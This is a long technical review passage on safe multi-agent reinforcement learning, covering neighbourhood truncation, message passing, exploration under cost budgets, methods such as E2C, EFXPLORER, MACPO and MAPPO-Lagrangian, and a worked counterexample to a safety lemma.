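In a large team, an agent may not need to know about every other agent. Truncation methods let its policy depend only on agents within κ links of it in a network, called its κ-hop neighbourhood. In a line of vehicles, for example, each vehicle takes account of the vehicles directly ahead and behind when κ = 1, and of the two nearest in each direction when κ = 2.

The justification is an assumption called spatial correlation decay, under which one agent's influence on another shrinks exponentially with the distance between them. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying et al., 2023) applies this idea to safe learning. It truncates a full policy by fixing the states of distant agents at arbitrary values, and it bounds the information lost. Its algorithm approaches a stationary point with an error proportional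 to φ^(2κ), where φ is between 0 and 1 and depends on how quickly influence fades.

Whether truncation is practical depends on φ. With φ = 0.5 and κ = 3, the factor is 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. With φ = 0.9, the factor at three hops is 0.53, and it takes about 20 hops to bring it down to 0.016. In most teams of robots, a 20-hop neighbourhood includes every robot, so truncation excludes none of them.

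Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, combine truncation with sequential updates. Their algorithm, Scal-MAPPO-L, is a variant of MAPPO-L, which adds a Lagrange multiplier for the safety cost to MAPPO. Each agent estimates its advantage from its κ-hop neighbourhood instead of the full state, and limits how far its policy can move in one update. Zhang, Li and colleagues proved that such updates can improve the team's reward and meet the cost limits if two decay assumptions hold. Agents exchange information with nearby agents during training, and their policies also use κ-hop information when they act.

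This method has been tested with continuous actions in Safe MAMuJoCo, a set of simulated robots in which different agents control different body parts, with obstacles in the environment. The presentation of *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that with κ of 3 or more, Scal-MAPPO-L came close to MAPPO-L and beat it in some tasks, although MAPPO-L uses the global state in training.

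The small team sizes weaken this evidence. One of the tasks, the "4 × 2 Ant", divides a four-legged robot among four agents with two joints each. In any connected network of four agents, every agent is within three links of every other, so κ = 3 includes the whole team. Tests with dozens of agents would show more clearly whether agents need distant information.

Whether the decay assumption holds also depends on how the agents behave. Suppose each vehicle in a line brakes slightly less than the vehicle ahead. A disturbance at the front then fades as it travels back. If each vehicle brakes slightly harder instead, the disturbance grows, and a vehicle far behind may have to make an emergency stop. Only the policies differ between the two cases, so three hops can be enough at one point in training and too few later, when the policies have changed.

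*A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (2026) addresses this dependence on the policy. Earlier results derived the decay from bounds on how strongly neighbours affect one another. The newer result gives a certificate that each agent can compute locally to decide whether κ hops are enough for the current policy. Its error term shrinks as λ^(κ+1), where λ here is a decay rate and not a multiplier. The certificate concerns the average reward, so a designer would still have to check separately that distant agents have little effect on the safety cost. In the communication network in *SafeDiSTL*, distant agents can have a large effect on that cost, because a broken link at the far end of the line immediately violates the team's limit.

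### Passing messages through a graph

Agents can obtain information from distant agents by relaying it between direct neighbours. In a graph neural network, each agent turns its observation into a list of numbers and sends that list to its neighbours. Each agent then combines the lists it receives, often with learned weights that favour the most relevant neighbours, and sends on the result. After κ rounds, each agent has received information from up to κ links away.

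Since the same network can process two neighbours or ten, a designer can train it on a small team and use it on a larger one. The agents can train with a central critic or with critics that also rely on messages. In either case they keep exchanging messages when they act, so a lost radio link can affect safety after deployment as well as during training. Any safety guarantee has to come from the training method, such as updates that respect a cost budget, or from a safety filter that corrects actions before the agents carry them out, because message passing provides none.

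Relaying information takes time. If each round takes 50 milliseconds, four rounds take 0.2 seconds, and two robots approaching each other at a combined 2 metres per second cover 0.4 metres in that time. The designer has to add this distance to the braking distance. If the agents instead save time by running one round per time step, information from four links away is several steps old when it arrives.

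The content of the messages matters too. Two corridor robots that exchange observations know each other's positions and current speeds, but each still chooses its next speed without knowing the other's choice. To use the whole triangle, at least one has to send its intended speed and keep to it. The robots may also need an identity number or a right-of-way rule to break ties. If they run the same network and their situations mirror each other, they compute the same distribution over speeds, which doesn't determine who should give way.

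### Acting on memory and estimates

Agents that share nothing have to estimate what they can't see from their own past observations. Rogalski and Welikala's patrolling agents each keep a map of the network with the last value they saw at every point. This value, called uncertainty, rises while a point goes unvisited and falls while an agent is there. A small neural network, the state estimator, uses the map to predict the current values, including those at points the agent can't see.

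The safety step masks moves to any point whose predicted value is less than 90% of the highest prediction. If this blocks every move, the agent goes to the reachable point with the highest predicted value. Rogalski and Welikala call the step a heuristic. It guarantees nothing because the predictions can be wrong. For instance, an agent does not know that a teammate visited a distant point a moment ago. Two agents may both head for it while another point goes unvisited.

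They tested teams of four agents on networks of 50, 100 and 200 points. The table gives the average uncertainty and the average "neglect time", the longest gap, in steps, between visits. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Uncertainty | Neglect time |
|---|---|---|
| Local memory, estimator and safety step | 1,736 | 1,177 |
| The same without the estimator | 1,770 | 1,241 |
| The same without the safety step | 3,006 | Maximum |
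| Centralised learning | 2,357 | 322 |
| Simple rule with full knowledge | 1,128 | 277 |

The local agents had 26% lower uncertainty than the centralised ones, but the centralised system trained with only one random seed and lacked several components of the published design on which Rogalski and Welikala based it. A simple rule with full knowledge of the network did better than both. The local agents also left points unattended for more than three times as long as the centralised ones did. This unattended time is the more relevant measure of safety here, and sharing information greatly reduced it.

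Removing the estimator raised the average uncertainty by about 2%, which is small beside a standard deviation of more than 800. Without the safety step, the agents did no better than agents that moved at random. Most of the benefit therefore came from a fixed rule about where to go next rather than from better knowledge of the hidden points.

The formal limit was also too loose to test safety. Rogalski and Welikala set the danger threshold at 500, the number of time steps per run, but capped the uncertainty of each point at 100, so no point could cross the threshold whatever the agents did.

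None of these tests used continuous actions. Rogalski and Welikala suggest dividing a continuous space into blocks and treating each block as a point in the network. In the corridor, this could keep two robots out of the same block. However, each robot would still have to choose a speed on the way to the next block, and whether that speed is safe would still depend on the other robot.

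## Exploring without breaking the limit

The corridor robots explore by adding random noise to their speeds. Suppose both robots aim for 0.4, which leaves a margin of 0.2 below their shared limit of 1, and each adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their speeds then add up to 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. The limit is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean, so the robots exceed it on about 7.9% of steps. Their chance of completing 100 independent steps without a violation is 0.921^100, or about 0.03%.

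| Noise per robot (standard deviation) | Violation on a given step | At least one violation in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.9% | 99.97% |
| 0.05 | 0.23% | 21% |
| 0.03 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

Training takes far more than 100 steps, though. Even with noise of 0.03, the robots have a 70% chance of at least one violation in a million steps, which *Co2PO* counts as the early part of training. Violations are more likely in larger teams because the robots' noise adds up. Four robots that each aim for 0.2 have the same total speed and margin, but with noise of 0.1 each they exceed the limit on about 16% of steps. A safety filter doesn't prevent these violations if the noise is added after it.

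The robots could also coordinate their noise. *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which two agents receive correlated random changes to their movements, so that they explore joint actions instead of separate ones. In the corridor, the robots' total speed stays at exactly 0.8 if one always speeds up by as much as the other slows down, but the violation rate doubles to 16% if both always change by the same amount in the same direction. With opposite noise, the robots need a shared source of random numbers and never test whether a higher total speed would be better.

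### When both robots have to change at once

Reducing the noise makes violations rarer, but it can keep the robots from finding the best joint behaviour. Suppose the robots push a crate side by side, with the same limit on their combined speed and the following team reward per step.

| | Second robot below 0.4 | Second robot at 0.4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| First robot below 0.4 | 1 | −2 |
| First robot at 0.4 or more | −2 | 3 |

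Both robots currently push at 0.2. Pushing at 0.4 together would be safe and would earn three times the reward, but a robot that speeds up alone turns the crate sideways. With noise of 0.1, each robot reaches 0.4 on 2.3% of steps, and both do so on about one step in 1,900. With noise of 0.05, both do so on about one step in a billion.

Even if the robots find the better pair once, policy-gradient training then makes the higher speed less likely. With noise of 0.1, a robot that speeds up gets an average reward of −1.89, because its partner is almost always slow, while a robot that stays slow gets 0.93. Speeding up is worthwhile only if the partner also speeds up at least 37.5% of the time.

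Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. Agents settle on actions that do tolerably well whatever their partners do, and miss a better combination. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows that policy-gradient methods are prone to it in continuous games because they search only near the current joint action. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through a similar game with three discrete actions, where the reward is 3 if both agents choose A and −6 if only one does. Choosing A is worthwhile only if the partner chooses it at least two-fifths of the time. Agents that start by choosing at random pick A only a third of the time, so they learn to avoid it.

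*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) offers one remedy, which is to ignore outcomes that are worse than expected by setting negative advantages to zero. A robot that speeds up alone then doesn't learn to avoid speeding up. The method beat strong baselines on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest, but these tests measured reward. If collisions count only as a penalty in the reward, setting negative advantages to zero also removes much of what an agent learns from a collision.

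### Learning to stand still

Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by learning early that not moving is safe. Suppose each robot has to reach a landmark on the other side of its partner. Early in training, a robot that sets off arrives in one run out of 20, for a reward of 1, and collides in one run out of four, at a safety cost of 1. If the Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable weight on the cost, is 1, setting off is worth 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.2 and standing still is worth 0, so both robots learn to stand still. The cost then drops to zero and the multiplier falls, so setting off would be worth trying again. But by then the robots nearly always sample speeds close to zero, so they collect little experience of moving.

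Aydeniz and colleagues observed this in simulated tasks with a learning opponent. Agents trained with Lagrangian MAPPO (MAPPO-L) stayed still early in training to avoid collisions and then failed the task.

Over-caution can also be milder. *Co2PO* reports averages for a group of continuous tasks in which agents must reach target speeds without incurring too much safety cost. The method it proposes lets agents warn one another when they predict danger and tolerates some violations early in training. MACPO is the constrained method by Gu and colleagues.

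| Method | Return early in training | Highest cost at any evaluation | Best return within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian MAPPO | 881 | 2 | 1,593 |
| Co2PO | 1,221 | 231 | 1,709 |
| MACPO | 622 | 79 | 738 |

Lagrangian MAPPO hardly violated the limit, but it learned more slowly and ended with a return about 7% lower than Co2PO's. Co2PO's peak cost was more than 100 times as high. Accepting that cost for a higher return may be a good trade in a simulator, but not on robots that can break. More violations don't reliably lead to better results, since MACPO had a higher peak cost than Lagrangian MAPPO and less than half its return. Co2PO's messages may account for some of its higher return.

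### Random actions or new observations

Designers often counter over-caution by rewarding exploration. Many methods do this with policy entropy, which measures how spread out an agent's choice of actions is in a given situation. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the common practice of adding policy entropy to the training objective. This encourages varied actions but can pull training away from the original goal.

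For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the entropy is log σ plus a constant, so an entropy bonus always favours a wider curve. Increasing σ from 0.05 to 0.1 for each corridor robot raises the entropy of its curve by log 2 ≈ 0.69 and makes violations about 34 times as frequent.

Observation entropy measures the spread of an agent's observations during a run. A robot that drives through every room of a building at a speed of exactly 0.4 has high observation entropy, even though its actions have no randomness. Observation entropy is low for a robot that moves randomly back and forth in one corner. An agent can therefore explore widely without choosing each action at random.

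### How E2C works

E2C (entropic exploration for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning) uses this second kind of entropy. Aydeniz and colleagues built it on Lagrangian MAPPO and left out the bonus for policy entropy. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The agents act with their current policies, and each stores its own observations from the run.
2. Each agent gets a novelty reward for every observation, which is higher the less the observation resembles earlier ones in that run.
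3. The program adjusts the Lagrange multipliers to the agents' safety costs.
4. Each agent updates its policy, using the reward and the weighted safety cost.
5. The critics learn to predict the new rewards and costs.

The program calculates the novelty reward in step 2 in one of two ways, depending on how complex the observations are. When they are simple, it groups similar ones together and gives a reward of 1/n, where n is the number of observations in that group so far, so the first earns 1 and the second 1/2. More complex observations rarely repeat, so the program measures the distance D from the new observation to its k-th nearest neighbour among the earlier ones and gives a reward of log(D + 1). An observation that nearly matches k earlier ones earns almost nothing, while one with D = 2 earns about 1.1.

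The reward also varies by task. In the simulated robot bodies, Aydeniz and colleagues added 0.3 times the novelty reward to the task reward. In the small particle worlds, they found the novelty reward was enough by itself. In the rover tasks, where rovers search for points of interest, they multiplied the novelty reward by the value of the point. This rewards new observations and also gives the rovers a hint about where to go.

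### What E2C achieved

Aydeniz and colleagues ran each method ten times on six kinds of task. In the rover tasks, several rovers must observe the same point at once, and the team receives its reward only at the end. In the particle tasks, three cooperating agents face an opponent that also learns. Collisions are the safety cost in both the rover and particle tasks. In the last two tasks, two agents control different joints of one simulated robot.

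| Task | Compared with | Result for E2C |
|---|---|---|
| Rovers, teams of 6, 8 and 10 | MAPPO without safety limits | Similar reward at about half the cost |
| Physical deception (particle) | Constrained MAPPO | Similar final reward; the team version reached its peak in about half the steps |
| Keep away and predator–prey (particle) | Constrained MAPPO | High reward at low cost, where the baselines were unreliable |
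| Ant and HalfCheetah (robot bodies) | Constrained MAPPO | Higher reward and lower cost |

The headline reduction in unsafe behaviour of up to 50% is measured against agents that had no safety limit, so it includes the effect of the multiplier as well as that of exploration.

The limits for the rover teams were also loose, ranging from 20 to 75 in runs of at most 80 steps. If the team's cost is 0 or 1 per step, as in the paper's definition, a limit of 20 allows a collision on a quarter of the steps in a full-length run. The limits for the robot bodies were stricter, at 5 for Ant and 20 for HalfCheetah in runs of up to 2,000 steps.

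E2C worked with both individual and team constraints. For a fair comparison, each agent's individual threshold was the team threshold divided by the number of agents. As the number of rovers grew, the team constraint led to better performance than individual constraints, including in the hardest task, where four of ten rovers had to observe a point together. One possible reason is that a rover working alone may use none of its share of the threshold, and a rover in a crowded area cannot use that share instead.

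The advantage did not appear in keep away or predator–prey, where the two kinds of constraint performed about equally well. A later paper, *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025), found that both versions of E2C earned more reward than constrained MAPPO in two particle tasks, but the team version was the best in only one of them. The robot bodies provide no evidence on this question because all the agents move the same body and the two formulations are equivalent.

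### Does novelty avoid the harm done by randomness?

Aydeniz and colleagues tested this with six rovers, each with its own constraint. They compared E2C with two versions of constrained MAPPO, one with a policy-entropy bonus and one without. In one test, two rovers had to observe a point together and the cost threshold was 2. The agents with the entropy bonus performed worst because they kept failing to meet the threshold, which made their multipliers keep growing. The agents without the bonus had a slightly lower cost than E2C but did much worse at the task. With a looser threshold and four rovers needed at each point, both baselines did better, but E2C still earned the most reward.

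This is good evidence that policy entropy can do harm under a tight limit. It is weaker evidence that novelty makes agents safer, since the agents without any bonus had the lowest cost. E2C's higher reward may also come partly from the hint about valuable points, which the baselines lacked. Aydeniz and colleagues list only one weight for policy entropy, 0.001. Hao and colleagues mention reducing the weight gradually during training, which might do less harm.

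The theoretical argument for E2C is weaker than the experimental evidence. A novelty reward can reverse the direction of a policy update, although Aydeniz and colleagues argue that it changes only the size of the gradient. If a task advantage of −1 combines with a novelty advantage of 2, the total is 1, and an action that would have become less likely becomes more likely. Novelty can also reward dangerous actions, because an agent's first collision usually produces a new observation. The safety cost then has to outweigh the novelty reward as well as any task reward.

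Policy entropy can also improve safety. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies a single agent that receives a large penalty for breaking a limit. Near the edge of the safe region, few actions are safe, so an agent with an entropy bonus does better by staying where more actions are safe. With a larger bonus, the learned policy stayed further from the limits but took longer to reach its target. This analysis covers the best policy after training, while the corridor calculation concerns violations during training, so both effects can occur in the same system.

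Observation entropy also has limits. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that rewarding varied states helps an agent cope with localised changes to its environment, but proves that entropy bonuses may reduce performance when the goal is to avoid rare bad outcomes. An agent's observations may also differ from the true state of its environment. *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (2024) derives bounds on the gap between the entropy of observations and that of true states. These bounds depend on how informative the observations are. For example, if two dead ends look the same to a robot's sensors, the robot gets little reward for exploring the second one.

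### New to one agent, old to the team

In E2C, each agent compares each new observation only with its own earlier ones. Hao and colleagues describe two agents that search two rooms. Once each has searched a different room, the team has seen both, but each agent still gets a novelty reward for going into the other's room.

*Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a small test in which rewarding agents for individual novelty helped them find the best joint solution more often. However, these rewards soon faded, and only agents rewarded for new combinations of observations found the solution consistently.

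*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) reports a similar weakness in the rover tasks. Teams using individual novelty performed moderately well with two points of interest. When there was only one distant point and every rover had to be there at the same time, they failed and kept searching the same areas. The paper's method instead rewards each agent for its contribution to the team's exploration. It compares the agent's latest observation with its previous one, given what its teammates observe at that moment. Teams of three to six rovers trained this way learned to reach the point together.

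The experiments recorded reward and coverage, but no safety cost. This matters because two robots unusually close together also produce a new combination of observations, so a method that seeks out new combinations could cause more near-collisions unless a separate limit prevents them.

### Exploring without lowering the team's return

Novelty rewards can also distract agents from their task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) found in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* that, on easy tasks, a single agent with a novelty reward can do worse than one without it. They addressed this by automatically adjusting the weight on novelty.

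Son, Jung and colleagues, in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, extend this approach to teams. Their method, EFXPLORER, maximises the agents' total novelty reward subject to

J_task(new joint policy) ≥ J_task(reference joint policy)

where J_task is the team's expected return and the reference is usually the previous policy. To solve this, they use the epigraph form, a rewriting of a constrained problem that needs no Lagrange multiplier. Each agent has a target z for its novelty reward, and every update depends on the smaller of two numbers:

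min{ task advantage, expected novelty above the target }

The update uses the smaller of two values: the action's task advantage and the amount by which it would exceed the novelty target. If the task advantage is −0.5 and the novelty surplus is 2, the update makes the action less likely, however new its results are. If the task advantage is 1 and the novelty surplus is 0.3, novelty determines the update. After each round, the program picks the most novel run among those whose return exceeded a moving average and moves the targets towards it.

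EFXPLORER's benefits depended on the task. When four agents had to push a heavy package together, it reached a normalised return of 1.07, compared with 0.80 for a version with fixed novelty targets. In two other tasks, EFXPLORER scored 1.00, while a plain weighted sum of task and novelty rewards averaged 0.99 and 1.00 across five different weights. On simulated robot bodies, EFXPLORER matched or slightly outperformed simpler methods. Son and colleagues also found that measuring novelty from an agent's own state worked better than using its full observations, as E2C does, because teammates' movements kept changing what each agent observed.

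The constraint in EFXPLORER concerns performance, not safety. In one of its test tasks, eight agents, four on each side, have to pass through a narrow corridor that admits at most two at a time. A collision costs 1.5 points, and an agent at its goal earns an extra 0.5 points per step. If one collision lets two agents each reach their goals four steps sooner, each loses 1.5 points but gains 2, so the team's return rises and the constraint allows the collision.

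Son and colleagues also tried a version based on an earlier safety method, which applies the value of the worst moment in a run to every step before it. This version made no progress on the package task because it treated every temporary drop in task performance as a violation. EFXPLORER learned the task partly because it accepts a short-term loss when later rewards are likely to make up for it. But later rewards cannot make up for a collision when the safety limit applies at every step. Son and colleagues leave combining their method with safety constraints to future work.

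## Training to an average cost budget

An exploration bonus such as E2C's needs an underlying training algorithm that keeps the expected safety cost within a budget. Most later papers compare their methods with two such algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian (also called Lagrangian MAPPO or MAPPO-L). Gu and colleagues introduced both in 2021 as the first safe multi-agent methods to work well on hard continuous-control tasks without a model of the environment. Both algorithms train their critics centrally, and each agent then acts on its own observations.

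The two algorithms treat the reward the same way but enforce the budget differently. MACPO solves a small constrained problem at every update, while MAPPO-Lagrangian subtracts a weighted safety cost from the reward.

### Why the agents take turns

Suppose two robots carrying a crate have to pass a pillar on the same side. The first goes left 60% of the time and the second 40%, so they pick the same side in 48% of runs. Since the second usually goes right, the first would do better by going right. By the same reasoning, the second would do better by going left. If both change at once, so that the first goes right 90% of the time and the second goes left 90% of the time, they pick the same side in only 18% of runs. If the first changes and the second then responds to the first's new policy, each goes right 90% of the time and they pick the same side in 82% of runs.

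MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian therefore update one agent at a time, in a random order that changes every round. The idea comes from *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which splits the advantage of a joint action into one term per agent. For two agents,

A(s, a1, a2) = A1(s, a1) + A2(s, a1, a2)

The first term is the advantage of a1 if the second agent keeps its current policy. The second term is the advantage that a2 adds once a1 is known. The paper proved that the team's expected reward never falls if each agent in turn improves its own term by enough to outweigh a penalty for changing its policy.

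The agents don't need new data between turns because the program can reweight the old data. The first robot's probability of going right has risen from 0.4 to 0.9. When the second robot updates, each recorded step in which the first went right therefore counts 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 times as much, and each step in which it went left counts 0.1 / 0.6 = 1/6 as much. With continuous actions, the weights are ratios of probability densities.

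### One MACPO update

The reward surrogate estimates, from the recorded data, how much a new policy would increase reward. On its turn, an agent looks for the policy that maximises this surrogate while meeting two conditions.

The safety constraint requires the current expected cost plus a cost surrogate to stay within the budget. The surrogate is the agent's average cost advantage under the new policy, over the states that the old policies visited.

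The other condition is a trust region, which keeps the new policy close to the old one. MACPO measures this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. For two bell curves with the same spread, it is half the square of the distance between their means, measured in standard deviations.

Solving this exactly for a neural network is impractical, so MACPO replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one:

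maximise g · x

subject to (J_C − d) + b · x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here x is the change in the policy's weights, J_C the current expected cost and d the budget. The vectors g and b show how fast the reward and cost surrogates rise with each weight. H describes how quickly the divergence grows, and δ is the size of the trust region.

For example, a policy might have only two weights. Increasing either weight raises the reward equally, so g = (1, 1), but only increasing the second raises the cost, so b = (0, 1). If H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.005, the step can be at most 0.1 long.

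| Current expected cost | Step x | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 under budget | (0.071, 0.071) | The budget does not matter yet |
| 0.02 under budget | (0.098, 0.020) | The agent uses up the slack and gains the rest of its reward from the first weight |
| 0.05 over budget | (0.087, −0.050) | The cost returns to the budget and the reward still rises |
| 0.20 over budget | (0, −0.100) | No allowed step meets the budget, so the agent only reduces cost |

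In the recovery step, shown in the last row, the program takes the longest allowed step towards a lower cost, regardless of the reward. Here the agent is still 0.10 over budget afterwards, so the cost has to be reduced further in the next round. In the other cases, the program tries the full step first and shortens it until the recorded data show a gain in reward and a cost within the budget.

These calculations are slow. For a network with 10,000 weights, H has 100 million entries, and MACPO needs an iterative method to find the direction of the step. Zhang and colleagues left MACPO out of the comparisons in their paper on Def-MARL, a method for zero violations, because earlier results showed that MACPO performs about as well as MAPPO-Lagrangian but takes far longer to train.

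### One MAPPO-Lagrangian update

MAPPO-Lagrangian keeps the random order and the reweighting but needs no H. Each agent has a multiplier λ for each of its costs and trains with PPO's clipped updates on the combined advantage

A_reward − λ A_cost

After each pass over the data, the multiplier changes too. In simplified form, with learning rate α,

λ ← max{0, λ + α (J_C − d)}

With α = 0.1 and a budget of 5, an expected cost of 8 raises λ by 0.3 and a cost of 4 lowers it by 0.1. The full formula also includes an estimate of how the new policy changes the cost.

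This procedure does not force any individual update to meet the budget. Gu and colleagues used five passes per round and acknowledged that five can be too few early in training.

### The original tests

Gu and colleagues built two sets of tasks to test the two algorithms. In Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which later researchers used to test Scal-MAPPO-L and E2C, the agents share control of a robot body. In Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, they control robot arms. An "ant" robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step in which it topples over or comes within 1.8 metres of a wall. A running "cheetah" incurs the same cost when it comes within 9 metres of a moving bomb. The budgets for MACPO ranged from 0.2 for the ant to 30 for two arms fitting a peg into a hole.

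Each method was run with five random seeds. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian started with unsafe policies, but quickly brought the cost to zero or nearly zero and kept it there. MACPO's cost fell more steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward and even beat plain MAPPO on the ant tasks. MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO, which have no safety constraint, exceeded the cost limits by a wide margin, though HAPPO earned the most reward throughout.

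These results made the two algorithms the standard baselines. Zhao and colleagues later reported better results than MACPO's on the same benchmarks with a simpler method. However, the tests left out the important case where one agent endangers another while staying safe itself. This couldn't happen because all the agents in each task faced the same physical danger, such as a robot coming too close to a wall or a peg touching an unsafe area.

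### A gap in the safety guarantee

Gu and colleagues also stated a theorem about an idealised version of the algorithm. If the agents start within their budgets, every round keeps them there and the team's expected reward never falls. The safety part rests on Lemma 4.3 in the paper, the bound that is supposed to let each agent check only its own costs as long as all the policies change only slightly. For agent i it is

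new cost ≤ old cost + cost surrogate of agent i + ν × (sum of all agents' largest KL divergences)

with ν = 4γ max|A_i| / (1 − γ)²

A_i is agent i's own cost advantage, and each divergence is the largest over all states.

The lemma is false as stated. Suppose agent 2 moves first and draws a push from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1. If the push is positive, agent 1 incurs a cost of 1 at the next step, whatever it does, and the run ends. With m = 0, the push is positive half the time, so with γ = 0.9 agent 1's expected cost is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If agent 2 raises m to 0.253, the push is positive 60% of the time and the expected cost rises to 0.54.

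Agent 1's actions don't affect its cost, so its cost advantages are all zero, which makes its surrogate and ν zero too. The lemma's upper bound on the new cost is 0.45, but the true cost is 0.54, which exceeds agent 1's budget of 0.5.

The example fits the paper's assumptions. Agent 1's cost depends only on the state and its own action. Agent 2, like the car that runs a red light, affects that cost only through the next state.

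The error is in the proof in the paper's Appendix A. The proof applies a single-agent result in which the change in cost depends on the advantage of the whole action, which for a team is the joint action. But it uses agent i's own advantage, which averages over the other agents' old policies and so leaves out the effect of their new ones. In the example, the joint-action advantage is 0.45 for a positive push and −0.45 for a negative one. Its average under agent 2's new policy is 0.6 × 0.45 − 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.09, which equals the rise that the lemma omits.

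The example also works when the advantages aren't exactly zero. Suppose agent 1 can respond to a push in two equally likely ways, one costing 1 and the other 0.99. Now ν is 1.8, and the idealised algorithm uses it to limit agent 2's step to try to keep agent 1 within its budget. The permitted divergence is 0.029, which lets agent 2 raise m to 0.24. Agent 1's cost then rises to about 0.53, above its budget of 0.5.

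Smaller steps do not solve the problem either. For small m, agent 1's cost rises by about 0.36m, while the divergence is m²/2. Halving m halves the actual rise but quarters the rise the lemma allows, so for any fixed ν the bound fails once the step is small enough.

Aydeniz and colleagues extended the lemma to team costs, but their version has the same gap. Their ν uses the joint-action advantage, so if the push costs the whole team 1, ν is 162 and the bound holds at m = 0.253. However, their surrogate for agent 1 still averages over agent 2's old policy, and the bound fails at m = 0.002, where the cost rises by about 0.0007 and the bound allows only 0.0003.

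The 2023 journal version, *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control*, states in its highlights that MACPO ensures both constraint satisfaction and steady improvement. The lemma appears to have no published correction.

### How much the gap matters

The consequences depend on which agents the cost applies to. Suppose four agents control one robot and all have the same cost, currently 0.02 under budget. Each may use the full 0.02, like the two robots that both used the same spare speed, and together they can end up about 0.06 over. In the next round, the cost is measured again and all four agents reduce it. The overshoot is therefore temporary, which helps explain how the original tests could go well despite the error.

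In the push example, the violation persists. Agent 1 learns in the next round that it is over budget but has no action that would help. Agent 2 could help, but this cost isn't on its list of costs to limit.

A designer can avoid this by giving each agent every cost its actions can cause, including costs to other agents. Another option is to use one shared cost and have each agent's cost surrogate account for the policies updated earlier in the round. Zheng and colleagues describe MACPO in this form, with sequential surrogates for both cost and reward. Agent 2's cost surrogate would then reflect the increase in shared cost from a larger m. They warn that sampling errors and approximations can still cause individual runs to exceed the budget.

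### From the theorem to the program

Even a corrected lemma would not apply to MACPO as it is run in practice. With the joint-action advantage, ν in the push example is 162. The divergence at m = 0.253 is 0.032, so the penalty term alone is about 5.2. Agent 1's cost can never exceed 0.9, so the bound would be true but too loose to be useful. Steps small enough to make it informative would make training extremely slow, so MACPO drops the penalty and uses a trust region whose size is set by hand.

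It makes several other changes:

- The theory assumes that each policy sees the full state, whereas the agents in the program see only their own observations.
- The theory limits the largest divergence in any state, and the program limits the average.
- The program replaces the cost with a straight line and estimates its slope from a limited sample.

The second change allows large policy shifts in rare states. The limit on the average divergence in the MuJoCo tests was 0.0065. A policy can meet this limit with no change in 99% of states and a divergence of 0.65 in the remaining 1%. For a bell curve, a divergence of 0.65 means moving the mean by 1.14 standard deviations. If the rare states are those next to a wall, the agent's behaviour changes most where mistakes do the most harm.

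The straight-line approximation is more accurate when updates are small. The corridor robots that both aim for 0.4 with noise of 0.1 exceed their limit on 7.9% of steps. An update at the 0.0065 limit lets each robot raise its average speed by about 0.011. If both robots do so, the approximation predicts violations on 10.2% of steps, and the true rate is 10.5%. If each raised its speed by 0.05 instead, the predicted rate would be 18% and the true rate 24%. In this example the approximation always underestimates the risk, because the violation rate curves upwards as the robots approach the limit.

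### A multiplier that can only rise

Robots that must never collide seem to need a budget of zero, with max{0, h} as the cost. But a zero budget breaks the logic of the multiplier, as Zhang and colleagues show. The update is now

λ ← λ + α × (total violation)

The total violation is never negative, so the multiplier λ rises after each violation and can never fall. But with a budget of 5, λ falls when the team's cost drops to 3, and the team can focus on the task again.

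Continuous actions make this worse because a policy that samples its actions from a normal distribution always has some chance of exceeding the limit. The multiplier therefore keeps rising even when it is already high enough to keep the robots' average speeds well inside the safe region.

The policy's gradient grows in proportion to λ whenever there is a violation. Suppose typical task advantages are around 1 and a violation has size 0.2. At λ = 5 the penalty is 1, comparable to a typical task advantage. At λ = 300 it is 60, so a single unlucky step can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones and push the policy far from what it had learned, causing sudden drops in performance during training. Researchers had seen the same instability in single-agent training, and Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the method DGPPO, add that training with a zero threshold also tends to produce poor policies.

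### A multiplier that hardly moves

The opposite fault is easier to miss. When Zhang and colleagues prepared MAPPO-Lagrangian for comparison, they found that its official code set the multiplier's learning rate to 10⁻⁷. Gu and colleagues list 10⁻³ in their paper, which is 10,000 times as high.

With noise of 0.05 each, the corridor robots exceed their limit on 0.23% of steps, so if a violation costs 1, a run of 100 steps has an expected cost of 0.23. If the budget is zero, the multiplier changes once per update, and the robots' behaviour stays the same, the multiplier rises by α × 0.23 × 100,000 over 100,000 updates.

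| Multiplier learning rate | Where it comes from | Total rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | Official code | 0.0023 |
| 10⁻³ | Settings in Gu and colleagues | 23 |
| 3 × 10⁻³ | Raised rate in Zhang and colleagues | 69 |
| 0.05 | Settings in Aydeniz and colleagues | 1,150 |

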